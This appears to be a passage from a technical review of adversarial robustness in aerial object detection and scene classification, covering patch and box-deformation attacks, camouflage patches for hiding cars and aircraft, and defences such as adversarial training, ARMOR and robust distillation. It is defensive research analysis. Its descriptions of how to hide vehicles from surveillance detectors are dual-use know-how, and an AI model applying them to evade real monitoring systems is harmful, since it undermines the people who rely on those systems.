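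Each candidate has four numbers for the centre, width and height of its box. It also has an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object, and a score for each class. The detector usually multiplies objectness by the class score to get the candidate's confidence. It then discards candidates below a threshold, and where several boxes cover the same object, it keeps the one with the highest confidence.

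A detector's objectness scores, class scores and box coordinates all depend on the same backbone, so an attacker who has the weights can compute a gradient for any of them. Lowering the objectness scores around a car hides it, while raising them over bare ground creates a false detection. *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection* (Chen and Chu, 2024), a review of the field, describes a background pattern called BADEI that can do either. Raising the score of a wrong class changes an object's label. *Task-Specific Importance-Awareness Matters* tests attacks of this kind on eleven detectors with two aerial datasets, DOTA and DIOR, and concentrates each attack on the predictions that are worth changing and easy to change. An attack on the four box coordinates can move or stretch a box without changing its label or confidence.

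### Why small objects suffer most

Whether a misplaced box counts as an error depends on its IoU. If a box of width w has the right size but sits d pixels too far to one side, the predicted and true boxes overlap across a width of w − d and together span w + d, so

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d).

A car 20 pixels wide whose box shifts sideways by 8 pixels has an IoU of 12/28 = 0.43, which fails the usual threshold of 0.5. For a building 200 pixels wide, the same shift gives an IoU of 192/208 = 0.92. A box meets the 0.5 threshold only if it shifts by at most a third of the object's width, and stricter thresholds allow only much smaller shifts.

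| IoU threshold | Largest sideways shift, 20-pixel car | Largest sideways shift, 200-pixel building |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.7 pixels | 67 pixels |
| 0.75 | 2.9 pixels | 29 pixels |
| 0.95 | 0.5 pixels | 5.1 pixels |

Diagonal shifts are worse, because the box loses overlap in both directions. For a square 20-pixel box, a shift of 4 pixels across and 4 down already gives an IoU of 0.47.

The design of YOLOv3 sharpens the contrast because each candidate's centre has to stay inside its own grid cell, which is 8 pixels wide on the finest grid and 32 on the coarsest. An attack can therefore move a small car's centre by up to 8 pixels, which is enough to fail the test. It can move a 200-pixel building's centre by at most 32 pixels along each axis, and even the full diagonal shift leaves an IoU of about 0.55. To make the building's box fail, the attacker would have to change its size as well,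 or make a neighbouring cell produce a more confident box.

### Average precision

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance as mean average precision (mAP). For each class, they rank all the predicted boxes by confidence and go down the list. A box is correct if it has the right label and overlaps a real object by at least the IoU threshold, and each object can be matched only once. At every point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Mei and colleagues define average precision (AP) as

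AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr,

where p(r) is the highest precision the detector reaches at recall r or above. The mAP is the mean of AP over all the classes. Some papers use a single IoU threshold of 0.5, and others average the results at ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

An attack that moves a detector's box can lower the AP more than one that deletes it. Suppose an image contains four cars and a detector outputs four boxes, which in order of confidence are correct, correct, wrong and correct. The AP is 0.69. If an attack hides the first car, so that its box disappears, the AP falls to 0.42. If the attack instead moves the first box far enough to fail the IoU test, the AP falls to 0.25, because the box now counts as a confident false alarm and the car also counts as missed.

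AP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their level. An attack that halved every score would leave AP unchanged, even if every car then fell below the detector's threshold. A high confidence score also doesn't mean that a box is well placed, since a box can slide halfway off an aircraft and still score 0.9. A direct test of localisation would measure how much IoU falls for the objects that a detector still finds and labels correctly under attack.

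### An attack on the shape of the box

One attack does target predicted bounding boxes. In *An adversarial example attack method based on predicted bounding box adaptive deformation*, Dai (2024) altered whole images to fool YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 on the aerial datasets DIOR and NWPU VHR-10.

Training a YOLO detector reduces three losses together, for the box, the class and the confidence. An attacker can raise all three, but Dai argues that the standard box loss is a poor target because one of its terms compares only the ratio of width to height. If the true box is 20 by 10 pixels and the predicted one is 40 by 20, that term is zero, although the IoU is only 0.25. Dai's attack therefore adds a loss that favours stretching the longer side of the box and shrinking the shorter one. Another term, based on the areas of the two boxes, keeps the attack from changing just one side. The attack then raises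 the combined loss using FGSM-style steps or PGD.

In the best case, the new loss cut the detector's accuracy on attacked images from 3.08% to 0.8%. Dai describes this as a 74% reduction, but it is a drop of 2.3 percentage points, and the ordinary attack had already destroyed almost all of the detector's accuracy. The loss aimed at the box therefore made a strong attack slightly stronger. The accuracy figure combines missed objects, wrong labels and misplaced boxes, so it does not measure how far the boxes moved.

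### Printed patches and model aircraft

The broadest comparison of aerial detectors is the other half of the 2023 benchmark by Mei and colleagues. They trained 20 detectors on DOTA images cut into 1,024×1,024-pixel tiles. Five were versions of YOLOv5, from YOLOv5n to YOLOv5x, which has about 87 million parameters. Of the other 15, one was built on a Swin transformer and the rest were convolutional.

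The detectors were tested against four kinds of adversarial patch, all optimised on RSOD, a dataset with 4,993 aircraft in 446 images. Two go on top of the aircraft. One of these is adapted from an attack that hides people from security cameras, and the other, APPA, adjusts its patches to objects of different sizes. The third is a version of APPA that puts the patch beside the aircraft. The fourth, the contextual background attack (CBA), fills the ground around the aircraft.

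In the digital tests, Mei and colleagues pasted the patches into image files and scored each detector relative to its own AP on clean images. YOLOv2 was the easiest to fool, and Faster R-CNN and SSD were also fairly easy. The Swin detector was the most robust overall, and the YOLOv5 versions were also robust across the attacks.

For the physical tests, they printed the patches and photographed 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale, which makes a 40-metre airliner 10 centimetres long. They recorded each detector's average confidence over the 18 aircraft and treated any aircraft scoring below 0.2 as unrecognised. Unrecognised aircraft appear to count as zero, so the average alone doesn't show how many aircraft were detected. An average of 0.012 could come from one aircraft scoring 0.22 and 17 that the detector missed, while an average of 0.3 could come from 18 low-confidence detections or six high-confidence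 ones.

The YOLOv5 results allow a fairer comparison of model sizes than the classifier benchmark did, because the versions share one design. YOLOv5n and YOLOv5s have the same layers, but YOLOv5n has half as many channels in each. For each kind of patch, the table averages the published scores over the 15 patches that Mei and colleagues made on detectors outside the YOLOv5 family, so no version is tested on a patch made on itself or a closely related model.

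| Version | Parameters (millions) | No patch | Security-camera patch on the aircraft | CBA patch in the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n | 1.9 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| YOLOv5s | 7.2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| YOLOv5m | 21 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| YOLOv5l | 47 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| YOLOv5x | 87 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

Patches on the aircraft did little harm to any version. With patches in the background, YOLOv5n kept 31% of its clean confidence and YOLOv5x kept 69%, and YOLOv5n lost the larger share for 14 of the 15 patches. This is some of the best evidence that a very small network for overhead images can be easier to fool than a large one. However, nearly all of the difference lies between YOLOv5n and YOLOv5s, and robustness did not improve between 7 million and 47 million parameters.

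Chen and Chu write that airborne detectors are more vulnerable because they have to be lightweight. Based on these results, that may be true of the smallest detectors but not of compact detectors in general. The evidence comes from one trained copy of each version and one set of 18 models, so repeating the tests with several trained copies of YOLOv5n and YOLOv5s would be more useful than another large benchmark.

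Larger models lose most of their advantage when the attacker has the weights. YOLOv5n recognised none of the 18 aircraft when the background patch was made on YOLOv5n. YOLOv5x averaged 0.057 against a patch made on YOLOv5x, so it recognised at most five.

Patches made on YOLOv5n also worked well against other detectors. Its background patch cut the average confidence of the other 19 detectors to about 0.10. (Mei and colleagues say this patch kept every detector below 0.208, but they report a score of 0.391 for YOLOv5m.) An attacker who wants to hide aircraft may therefore be able to do all the computing on the smallest detector, even though perturbations made on compact classifiers had transferred poorly to other classifiers.

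### Why the background matters so much

Ten of the 20 detectors failed to recognise any aircraft when attacked with CBA patches made using the same detector, even though these patches do not cover the aircraft. This is probably because each convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions, so after many layers a single grid cell depends on a wide area of the image. If that area is 200 pixels across and the aircraft is 40, the aircraft's box fills only 4% of it.

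In ordinary images, the surroundings help a detector recognise aircraft, because aircraft stand on runways and aprons. If a detector has learned to rely on this context, an attacker can alter the surroundings too, a much larger area than the top of a wing. Small objects in overhead images are especially vulnerable because they take up so little of the image compared with their surroundings.

The APPA patches beside the aircraft barely worked, leaving YOLOv5n at 0.79 and YOLOv5x at 0.88, so placing a patch outside the aircraft is not enough by itself. CBA instead traces the outline of each aircraft and optimises the pixels right around it, where they have the most influence. At full size, this would mean repainting the ground around every parked aircraft. The model scenes also leave out the haze and distance between a real airfield and a satellite.

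### Real cars from 40 and 60 metres

Several of the researchers who attacked the cloud detector also tested patches outdoors on full-sized cars. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained YOLOv3 to find cars in overhead images. They filmed a side street from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The attacker had the detector's weights.

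They tried two designs. The first was a sheet of 1,189 by 841 millimetres, the size of A0 paper, on the roof of the car. The second was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, on the ground around it. A driver could park inside the strips without touching the car. To optimise a patch P, Du and colleagues minimised

max(S) + 0.01 × NPS(P) + 2.5 × TV(P),

where S is the set of all objectness scores in the image, NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and TV penalises sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. The loss uses the maximum score because a car stays visible as long as even one of the thousands of candidate boxes still scores highly.

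Tests on image files included a patch of random colours as a control, which the cloud study lacked. In the side street, the random roof patch lowered objectness by 29% and the optimised one by 71%. In the car park, the figures were 51% and 88%. More than half of the optimised patch's effect in the car park may therefore have come from covering part of the roof with anything unusual.

In the outdoor tests, Du and colleagues divided each car's average objectness score with the printed patch by its average score without one. A ratio of 0.25 means that the patch reduced the average score by three quarters.

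| Scene | Car | Patch | Conditions | Objectness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, 40 m | Grey | Roof | Sun, parked | 0.251 |
| Side street, 40 m | Grey | Roof | Shade, parked | 0.255 |
| Side street, 40 m | Grey | Roof | Sun and shade, moving | 0.343 |
| Side street, 40 m | Grey | Ground | Sun, parked | 0.429 |
| Side street, 40 m | White | Roof | Sun, parked | 0.285 |
| Side street, 40 m | White | Roof | Shade, parked | 0.197 |
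| Side street, 40 m | White | Roof | Sun and shade, moving | 0.286 |
| Side street, 40 m | White | Ground | Sun, parked | 0.748 |
| Car park, 60 m | Grey | Roof | Sun, parked | 0.509 |
| Car park, 60 m | White | Roof | Sun, parked | 0.746 |
| Car park, 60 m | Blue | Roof | Shade, parked | 0.208 |

Lighting made no difference to detection of the grey car in the side street, while the white car was somewhat harder to detect in the shade. The very low ratio for the blue car in the car park cannot be attributed to shade, because nobody filmed that car in the sun for comparison and its score without a patch was already lower than the others'.

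The roof patch was much less effective from the greater height on both the grey and the white car. Distance is a plausible explanation, since fine detail in a pattern blurs as each pixel covers more ground. The experiment can't isolate the effect of distance, however, because the two scenes also had different cameras, backgrounds and patches. Filming one patched car from several heights would separate distance from these other differences.

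The ground strips outperformed the roof patch in the digital test, lowering objectness by 81%, but did worse than the roof patch outdoors. Adding simulated weather while optimising a roof patch did not help, even when the test images contained the same kind of weather. Simulation evidently does not reliably predict which design will work once printed.

The ratios also don't measure changes in the boxes' positions. In the digital tests, Du and colleagues matched each original detection to the highest-scoring box that overlapped it enough, so a box that had shifted some way off its car could still count as the same detection.

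A vivid patch on a car roof is easy for a person to spot, which limits its use. Kong, Liang and Ren (2024), in *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, used an image generator to keep the patch close to the colours of the ground. They gave the generator a prompt such as "desert, sand, camouflage" and optimised a small perturbation to its starting image, so that the adversarial pattern appeared as texture instead of bright colour. On two datasets of cars seen from drones, the disguised patches performed within 2 mAP points of an unrestricted patch, and they outperformed it in some printed tests.

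### Training detectors to resist

Adversarial training is harder for a detector than for a classifier because it has to cover several losses. The perturbation that most damages the class scores may hardly affect the boxes. Because the outputs share a backbone, training that corrects one can also make another worse.

Ci, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*, generate their training images by raising the class, box and confidence losses together. They also weight the loss by class, so that making the detector more robust on common objects does not make it less robust on rarer ones. This suits mAP, which counts every class equally. On DIOR and on PASCAL VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, they report a substantial rise in mAP under PGD with high accuracy on clean images. The method defends against faint changes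 to the image file, not against printed patches, and would need to be tested separately on a compact detector.

The most thorough test of a defence against patches is *ARMOR*, by Wang, Lau and colleagues (August 2026). They address the problem that a new camera site may supply only a few hundred labelled images, too few for ordinary adversarial training. They found that adversarial fine-tuning was unstable in this setting and gave poor results even on clean images. Their main experiment uses the large YOLOv3 detector and 843 images of the side street from the 2021 car study, 780 for training and 63 for testing.

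ARMOR uses the boxes that people have already drawn around the cars. After ordinary fine-tuning, a second phase paints everything outside the boxes black and puts a patch of random colours on each car. The black background stops the detector from relying on context, and the random patches train it to recognise cars with something on their roofs. The third phase adds the original images back, because without them the detector learns that anything not black is a car and reports false cars all over an ordinary street.

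Wang and colleagues tested each stage against two roof patches. They made the transfer patch on the original detector, before any training on the street. They made the defence-aware patch, an adaptive attack, with full knowledge of the defended detector's weights and training method.

| Training | Confidence, clean | Confidence, transfer patch | Confidence, defence-aware patch | AP, defence-aware patch |
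|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| With random patches added | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| With black backgrounds as well | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| All three phases | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The full method greatly improves confidence, scoring 0.62 against the defence-aware patch, while the other defences in the comparison scored between 0.14 and 0.30. It adds almost nothing to AP, because plain fine-tuning already reached 0.95. The patch had pushed the cars' scores far below the usual threshold of 0.5, but nearly all the cars still scored higher than the false alarms. An operator of that camera might recover many of them just by lowering the threshold, without further training. That would be riskier with a moving camera or an unfamiliar scene, where more of the background looks like a car. ARMOR's main advantage is that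 it keeps cars above a normal threshold, and comparing it with simply lowering the threshold would show how much this advantage matters.

Wang and colleagues varied the defence-aware attack in five ways, and the most damaging change, starting from a random patch instead of the transfer patch, lowered ARMOR's result from 0.62 to 0.48. Another, which lowered the average score instead of the highest, gave 0.52. An attacker could combine the two. Still, 0.48 is well above the other defences' results against the original attack, which was an easier test because its patch targeted only the underlying fine-tuned detector.

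Wang and colleagues believe that ARMOR works by making the detector rely only on features of the cars. They report that its internal features vary along slightly fewer dimensions than the original detector's, 1.64 against 1.74. This is weak support because the standard deviations are above 0.5. The original detector had also never been trained on the street, so ordinary fine-tuning could explain the difference. The jump in confidence from 0.25 to 0.59 when the backgrounds were blacked out is much better evidence.

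A detector trained this way should also resist patches on the ground. Against the ground strips from the 2021 study, ARMOR kept a confidence of 0.78, compared with 0.21 to 0.66 for the other defences. But those strips were made without knowledge of the defence. Wang and colleagues did not make a defence-aware version, which would have taken over 600 times as much computing as a roof patch. A pattern that fills the ground up to the object, as in CBA, would be an even harder test.

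The defence still worked when the patch was printed. With a printed transfer patch on a car roof, ARMOR's confidence was 0.75, compared with 0.38 for the fine-tuned detector. In drone footage of a car park (541 images in all), ARMOR scored 0.71 against a defence-aware patch inserted digitally, and fine-tuning scored 0.43. ARMOR's weak point was motion blur, which Wang and colleagues tested with palm-sized toy cars. Its confidence on cars without patches was only 0.65, compared with 0.95 for fine-tuning, perhaps because blur does more harm to a detector that depends on the car's appearance. On cars with a patch, ARMOR was again ahead, at 0.59 to 0.23.

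Only one of these experiments used a compact detector, YOLOv11n, which takes up 5 megabytes compared with 241 for YOLOv3. After fine-tuning, its confidence was 0.66 on clean images and 0.55 under the transfer patch, while with ARMOR it was 0.68 on both. However, the patch had been made on YOLOv3 and did only modest harm to YOLOv11n even without the defence. A patch made on YOLOv11n itself would be a much harder test, given how completely YOLOv5n failed to detect the model aircraft when the attacker had its weights.

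## Training experiments: adversarial training and robust teachers

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a scene classifier harder to fool, and most other training-based defences build on it. It changes a network's weights but not its layers, so the trained network needs no more memory or power than the original. It should therefore suit small hardware, but most experiments on overhead images have used networks the size of ResNet-18 (about 11 million parameters) or larger.

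### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst version of each image that fits within the perturbation budget:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

Here f_θ is the network, E is the average over training images x and their labels y, and δ is the perturbation. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a real network, so PGD provides an approximation. One training step works like this:

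1. Take a batch of labelled images and move each to a random point within the budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on the images, for example ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using their original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, then discard the perturbed images.

In adversarial training, each batch needs new perturbations because the weights have changed since the last one. A network trained on one fixed set of adversarial images may learn to resist only those.

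Each PGD step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training step. Ten PGD steps and one weight update should therefore take about 11 times as long as ordinary training. Rogannagari and Islam (2025), in *MTFM*, measured almost exactly that ratio for ResNet-152 on EuroSAT, where an epoch took 1,880 seconds instead of 171. The ratio was only 5.9 for ResNet-18, perhaps because loading the images takes a fixed time that PGD does not repeat.

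All of this extra work, including the PGD iterations, happens on the training computer, and the drone still makes a single forward pass per image. *Adversarial Training for Aerial Disaster Recognition* (Kose and Zhou, 2025) mistakenly states that the number of PGD iterations directly affects inference time on a drone.

### Disaster images from AIDERV2

Kose and Zhou's experiment illustrates what adversarial training can do for aerial images and how hard the results can be to interpret. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 using 4,000 AIDERV2 images, 1,000 from each class, and held out 400 of them for testing. They then attacked the model with PGD at perturbation budgets of 4, 8 and 16/255, varying the step size and the number of steps. For the defence, they trained on an equal mix of clean and PGD images.

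The table shows results for 30 steps of size 0.020 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.25% | 91.00% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 31.25% | 78.2% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 27.50% | 76.5% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 22.25% | 75.0% |

Across all settings, accuracy fell as low as 21.00% with ordinary training but never below 75.0% with adversarial training. With 400 test images, the 95% margin of error near 75% is about ±4 points. Chance could therefore explain the differences between the three budgets after adversarial training, but not the gain of around 50 points.

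The loss of 2.25 points on clean images was unevenly spread across classes. The hardened network misclassified 23 of the 300 disaster images, compared with 8 before. It missed nine floods instead of two and eight fires instead of two. It also raised fewer false alarms, mislabelling 13 normal scenes instead of 19. A rescue team would probably prefer the original network's errors, so it is worth checking each class separately when hardening a disaster classifier.

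The attack also appears to have been too weak. An undefended ResNet-50 should keep almost no accuracy under a strong white-box attack, and in the 2023 benchmark on AID it kept less than 0.05% under AutoAttack. Here, ten steps of size 0.001, which can change a pixel value by at most 2.55/255, cut accuracy to 31%. Allowing changes six times as large lowered accuracy by only another ten points. The attack had little effect on about a fifth of the images.

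Gradient masking may be the reason, if the network was so confident about these images that their gradients rounded to zero. The hardened network could have the same problem, since it reached 100% accuracy on clean training images. In that case, some of its 75% accuracy under attack would come from a stalled attack. AutoAttack would be a good check, because one of its four attacks needs no gradients. The hardened network's accuracy at 16/255 was also still falling as the attack took more steps, from 79.2% after ten steps to 76.5% after 20 and 75.0% after 30.

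The results after training include an accuracy of 85.1%, which a single test on 400 images cannot produce because each image is worth 0.25 percentage points. The figure may be an average over several runs.

Kose and Zhou tried only white-box PGD. They left transfer attacks, attacks by repeated queries and lighter networks such as MobileNet to future work.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy because it teaches a model to ignore useful information that an attacker can fake. A simplified version of an example that Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues published in 2018 illustrates this. Suppose one bold cue in an image, such as the outline of a runway, gives the right label 90% of the time. A hundred faint texture cues together give the right label 99% of the time, but each is so faint that a change within the budget can reverse it. Ordinary training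 favours the faint cues, which give 99% accuracy on clean images and about 1% under attack. Adversarial training favours the bold cue, which gives 90% on both, so clean accuracy falls by nine points.

The penalty on overhead images can be much larger than it was on AIDERV2. *Improve Adversarial Robustness of AI Models in Remote Sensing* (Tasneem and Islam, 2024) tested several training methods on EuroSAT and AID. The paper's approach trains the network to keep its explanation maps stable when the image is perturbed. These maps show which parts of an image most influenced the network's answer. The table gives one set of the paper's results under the weakest and strongest of six PGD attacks.

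| Training | Clean | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88% | 3% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 80.5% | 62.5% | 1.5% |
| Stable explanations and adversarial | 45.5% | 41% | 21.5% |

The method that resisted the strongest attack best mislabelled more than half of the clean images, so few operators would want it. Adversarial training is a much better choice against a weak attacker, but it gave almost no protection against the strongest attack.

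Tasneem and Islam also trained on composite images, made by pasting the most informative region of one image into another. One version of their method scored 80% on clean images and 22.1% under the strongest PGD attack. This appears to ease the trade-off, but the 22.1% is probably an error or a failed attack. The same version scored 2.1% under the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without the random start, and the two attacks gave almost identical results for four of the six training methods.

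Mixing clean images into adversarial training, as Kose and Zhou did, is a common way to protect clean accuracy. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with a ResNet-18 on hyperspectral images, which record hundreds of narrow bands. They started from RSAT, an adversarial training method designed for overhead images. RSAT first trains the network on clean images, then trains it on the sum of the clean and adversarial losses. Zhang and colleagues tested these two changes separately and together. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack.

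| Training | Pavia | Houston | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 97.09% / 72.85% | 92.50% / 27.52% | 88.14% / 77.77% |
| With clean pretraining | 88.00% / 30.59% | 41.33% / 10.11% | 93.36% / 35.15% |
| With clean images in the loss | 97.23% / 61.01% | 91.92% / 22.18% | 66.70% / 36.53% |
| With both (RSAT) | 86.82% / 25.22% | 95.84% / 3.58% | 94.25% / 36.91% |

Standard adversarial training produced the most robust networks on all three datasets. Adding clean images to the loss lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 5 to 41 points and raised clean accuracy only on Pavia, by 0.14 points. Clean pretraining reduced robustness even more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both changes make the network overconfident about clean images.

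I would not read too much into the size of these effects.

Clean accuracy on Houston ranged from 41% with pretraining alone to 96% with both changes, so the training may have been unstable, and repeated runs would help check this. Robust accuracy also varied widely with the attack. On Houston, the network with standard adversarial training kept 83.85% accuracy under C&W but only 27.52% under AutoAttack.

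Hyperspectral results may not carry over to ordinary satellite images. On the hyperspectral datasets, adversarial training caused models to mislabel samples from many classes as one dominant class, such as labelling bare soil as meadow. Zhang and colleagues did not find this pattern on EuroSAT, where the errors were spread more evenly.

### A compact classifier hardened on overhead images

Similar-looking classes and scarce labels make adversarial training difficult on overhead scenes. *Reconstruction-Assisted and Distance-Optimized Adversarial Training* (2023) addresses both problems. The method adds a loss term that pushes the classes further apart, and it uses a second network to remove perturbations from adversarial images, which produces better training samples. On UC Merced and AID, it performed better than earlier defences under several attacks.

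MIDANet, the network Li, Xie and colleagues (2025) used in *Robust Representation Learning Based on Deep Mutual Information for Scene Classification*, is small enough to count as compact, although they do not present it that way. It has four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The layer sizes imply about 1.7 million weights, fewer than MobileNetV2 has.

The method treats clean and adversarial images as two domains, much like images from two different sensors. During training, a discriminator network learns to classify images as clean or adversarial from their features, while the main network learns to produce features that prevent this. If the features are the same for both, a classifier trained on clean images should also work on adversarial ones.

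Features could also look the same because they contain very little information. To prevent this, MIDANet maximises the mutual information between the image and its features, a measure of how much one reveals about the other:

I(X; Z) = Σ p(x, z) · log( p(x, z) / (p(x) · p(z)) ).

This is zero when the image X and the features Z are unrelated. Nobody can calculate it directly for real images, so two more auxiliary networks estimate it, one from local details and one from the whole scene. None of the auxiliary networks is needed after training.

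On UC Merced, with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8% | 72.7% |
| Adversarial | 76.1% | 75.0% |
| MIDANet | 80.9% | 80.3% |

MIDANet seems to gain nearly all the robustness while losing less than two points of clean accuracy. But the ordinary network kept 72.7% accuracy under attack, and a strong white-box attack at this budget should have reduced that to almost nothing. Li, Xie and colleagues set PGD's "iteration step" to 1, which may mean it took a single step. They also appear to have made one set of adversarial images and tested every network on it. If so, the test was a transfer attack for at least some of the networks, and it can't show how MIDANet would do against an attacker who has its weights.

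Ordinary adversarial training needs no extra labelling, because each adversarial image keeps the label of the clean image it came from. This contradicts the argument that labelled adversarial images are expensive to obtain.

Unlike adversarial training, MIDANet also adds computation when the model is used, because it classifies each image at six sizes, from half to 1.75 times the original width. Since computation grows with the image's area, this takes about 8.7 times as much computation as classifying it once at its original size. A satellite or drone might have to skip the extra sizes, which would probably lower the accuracy.

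### Learning from a robust teacher

Small networks often lack the capacity to do well in adversarial training. Distillation can help by training a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large network, the teacher, that has already been trained. These outputs give the student more information than a label such as "airport" because they also show which other classes the image resembles.

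The usual method brings out these resemblances by dividing the teacher's scores by a temperature τ before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the scores are 5 for "airport", 2 for "industrial area" and 1 for "forest". At τ = 1 the probabilities are 94%, 5% and 2%. At τ = 4 they are 54%, 26% and 20%, so the student gets a clearer signal about the second and third choices.

Early experiments suggested that distillation alone made networks less sensitive to gradient-based attacks, but the C&W attacks defeated this defence. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) reports that later research showed the robustness comes from adversarial training, and distillation passes it on efficiently.

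Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, therefore combined the two. Their method, ARD, was the first to distil from an adversarially trained teacher in this way, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The student minimises a loss of the form

α · CE(S(x), y) + (1 − α) · τ² · KL( T(x) ‖ S(x*) ),

where S is the student, T is the teacher, CE is the ordinary training loss and α sets the balance between the terms. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, with both softened by τ. The teacher sees the clean image x while the student sees the adversarial image x*, so the student learns to answer under attack as the teacher would without one.

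On CIFAR-10, a MobileNetV2 student with a robust ResNet-18 teacher reached 50.22% robust accuracy using adversarially robust distillation (ARD). Distilling from the same teacher using only clean images gave a surprisingly high 38.21%.

### Teachers trained on other overhead images

Rogannagari and Islam tested whether robustness can also transfer from one overhead dataset to another, which would help with small datasets such as UC Merced. They trained teachers on EuroSAT or on PatternNet, a set of about 30,000 aerial images in 38 classes. They trained students on UC Merced or AID.

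Their method, multi-teacher feature matching (MTFM), uses two ResNet-152 teachers, one trained normally and one trained against PGD. The datasets have different classes, so the student can't copy the teachers' labels. It learns to match their internal features instead, by minimising

L = 0.2 · CE + λₙ · (1 − cos(s, tₙ)) + λₐ · (1 − cos(s, tₐ)),

where s is the student's feature vector, tₙ and tₐ are those of the normal and adversarially trained teachers, and cos is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The weights λₙ and λₐ add up to 1 and shift towards whichever teacher the student matches less well. If the mismatch is 0.1 with the normal teacher and 0.3 with the robust one, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75.

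The attack was a patch designed to make the network output a chosen wrong label. The table shows results for ResNet-50 students and the largest patch, 64×64 pixels, which covers 8% of the image. "Fine-tuned" means Rogannagari and Islam trained a single ResNet-50 against PGD on the source dataset, then adapted it to the target. MTARD is an older two-teacher method that compares outputs, so its teachers need the same classes as the student. Times are in seconds per pass through the training data.

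| Training | UC Merced: clean | Patched | Time | AID: clean | Patched | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.09% | 15.83% | 32 | 91.73% | 3.97% | 50 |
| PGD | 85.56% | 70.00% | 93 | 84.87% | 45.93% | 314 |
| MTARD | 86.82% | 77.17% | 110 | 76.43% | 67.45% | 369 |
| Fine-tuned, from PatternNet | 92.85% | 82.83% | 33 | 78.07% | 69.33% | 39 |
| MTFM, from PatternNet | 90.95% | 81.83% | 38 | 88.23% | 76.97% | 81 |
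| Fine-tuned, from EuroSAT | 82.70% | 77.00% | 33 | 88.00% | 81.52% | 53 |
| MTFM, from EuroSAT | 90.95% | 79.00% | 38 | 90.01% | 76.66% | 79 |

MTFM was more accurate than direct PGD training on both clean and patched images in every case. It was also more accurate than simple fine-tuning on clean images in three of the four pairings, but on patched images each method was ahead in two. The UC Merced test set has only 210 images, so differences of a few points there mean little.

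The comparison puts ordinary training at a disadvantage because Rogannagari and Islam made the patches on the ordinary networks. The top row therefore shows a white-box attack, while the other rows show transfer attacks. Some of the improvement may come only from the networks having different weights. Testing the same patches on a second ordinary network, trained from a different random start, would show how much. A patch made on the MTFM student itself would be a harder test.

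The training times also exclude the teachers. The two PatternNet teachers took about 28,400 seconds (nearly eight hours) to train, with ten passes through the data each. Training a ResNet-50 against PGD directly on AID took about 3,100 seconds, and training the MTFM student took about 800. The time saved would therefore exceed the teachers' training time only after 13 students of that size. MTFM saves time for an organisation that trains many networks or can download a robust teacher, but not for one that has to train the teachers for a single classifier.

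Fine-tuning looks better for the smaller ResNet-18. Against the largest patch, it beat MTFM with ResNet-152 teachers in three of the four pairings. In one of these, with PatternNet as the source and UC Merced as the target, fine-tuning scored 77.50%, compared with 63.66% for direct PGD training and 61.33% for MTFM. If this trend continues to smaller networks, the best approach for a MobileNet may be to train it against PGD on a large overhead dataset and then fine-tune it on the small target dataset.

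The choice of how many layers to fine-tune also trades clean accuracy against robustness to patches. Rogannagari and Islam took a robust ResNet-50 with an added attention module and adapted it from PatternNet to AID in three ways. Retraining every layer gave 89.73% accuracy on clean images and 50.65% with the largest patch. Retraining only the last layer gave 77.9% and 64.30%. Freezing the first 25 layers and retraining the rest gave 89.30% and 61.6%, close to the best result on each measure.

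### MobileNetV2 students on ordinary photographs

No published study appears to have trained a MobileNet-sized student from a robust teacher on overhead images. The closest evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of ordinary photographs. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared many training methods for a ten-label MobileNetV2 with about 2.2 million parameters. The teacher was a Wide ResNet with about 46 million parameters. All attacks had a perturbation budget of 8/255.

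| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, ordinary | 91.82% | 0.00% |
| MobileNetV2, standard adversarial training | 79.99% | 45.11% |
| MobileNetV2, improved adversarial training (ST) | 80.05% | 47.12% |
| MobileNetV2, ARD | 81.80% | 48.67% |
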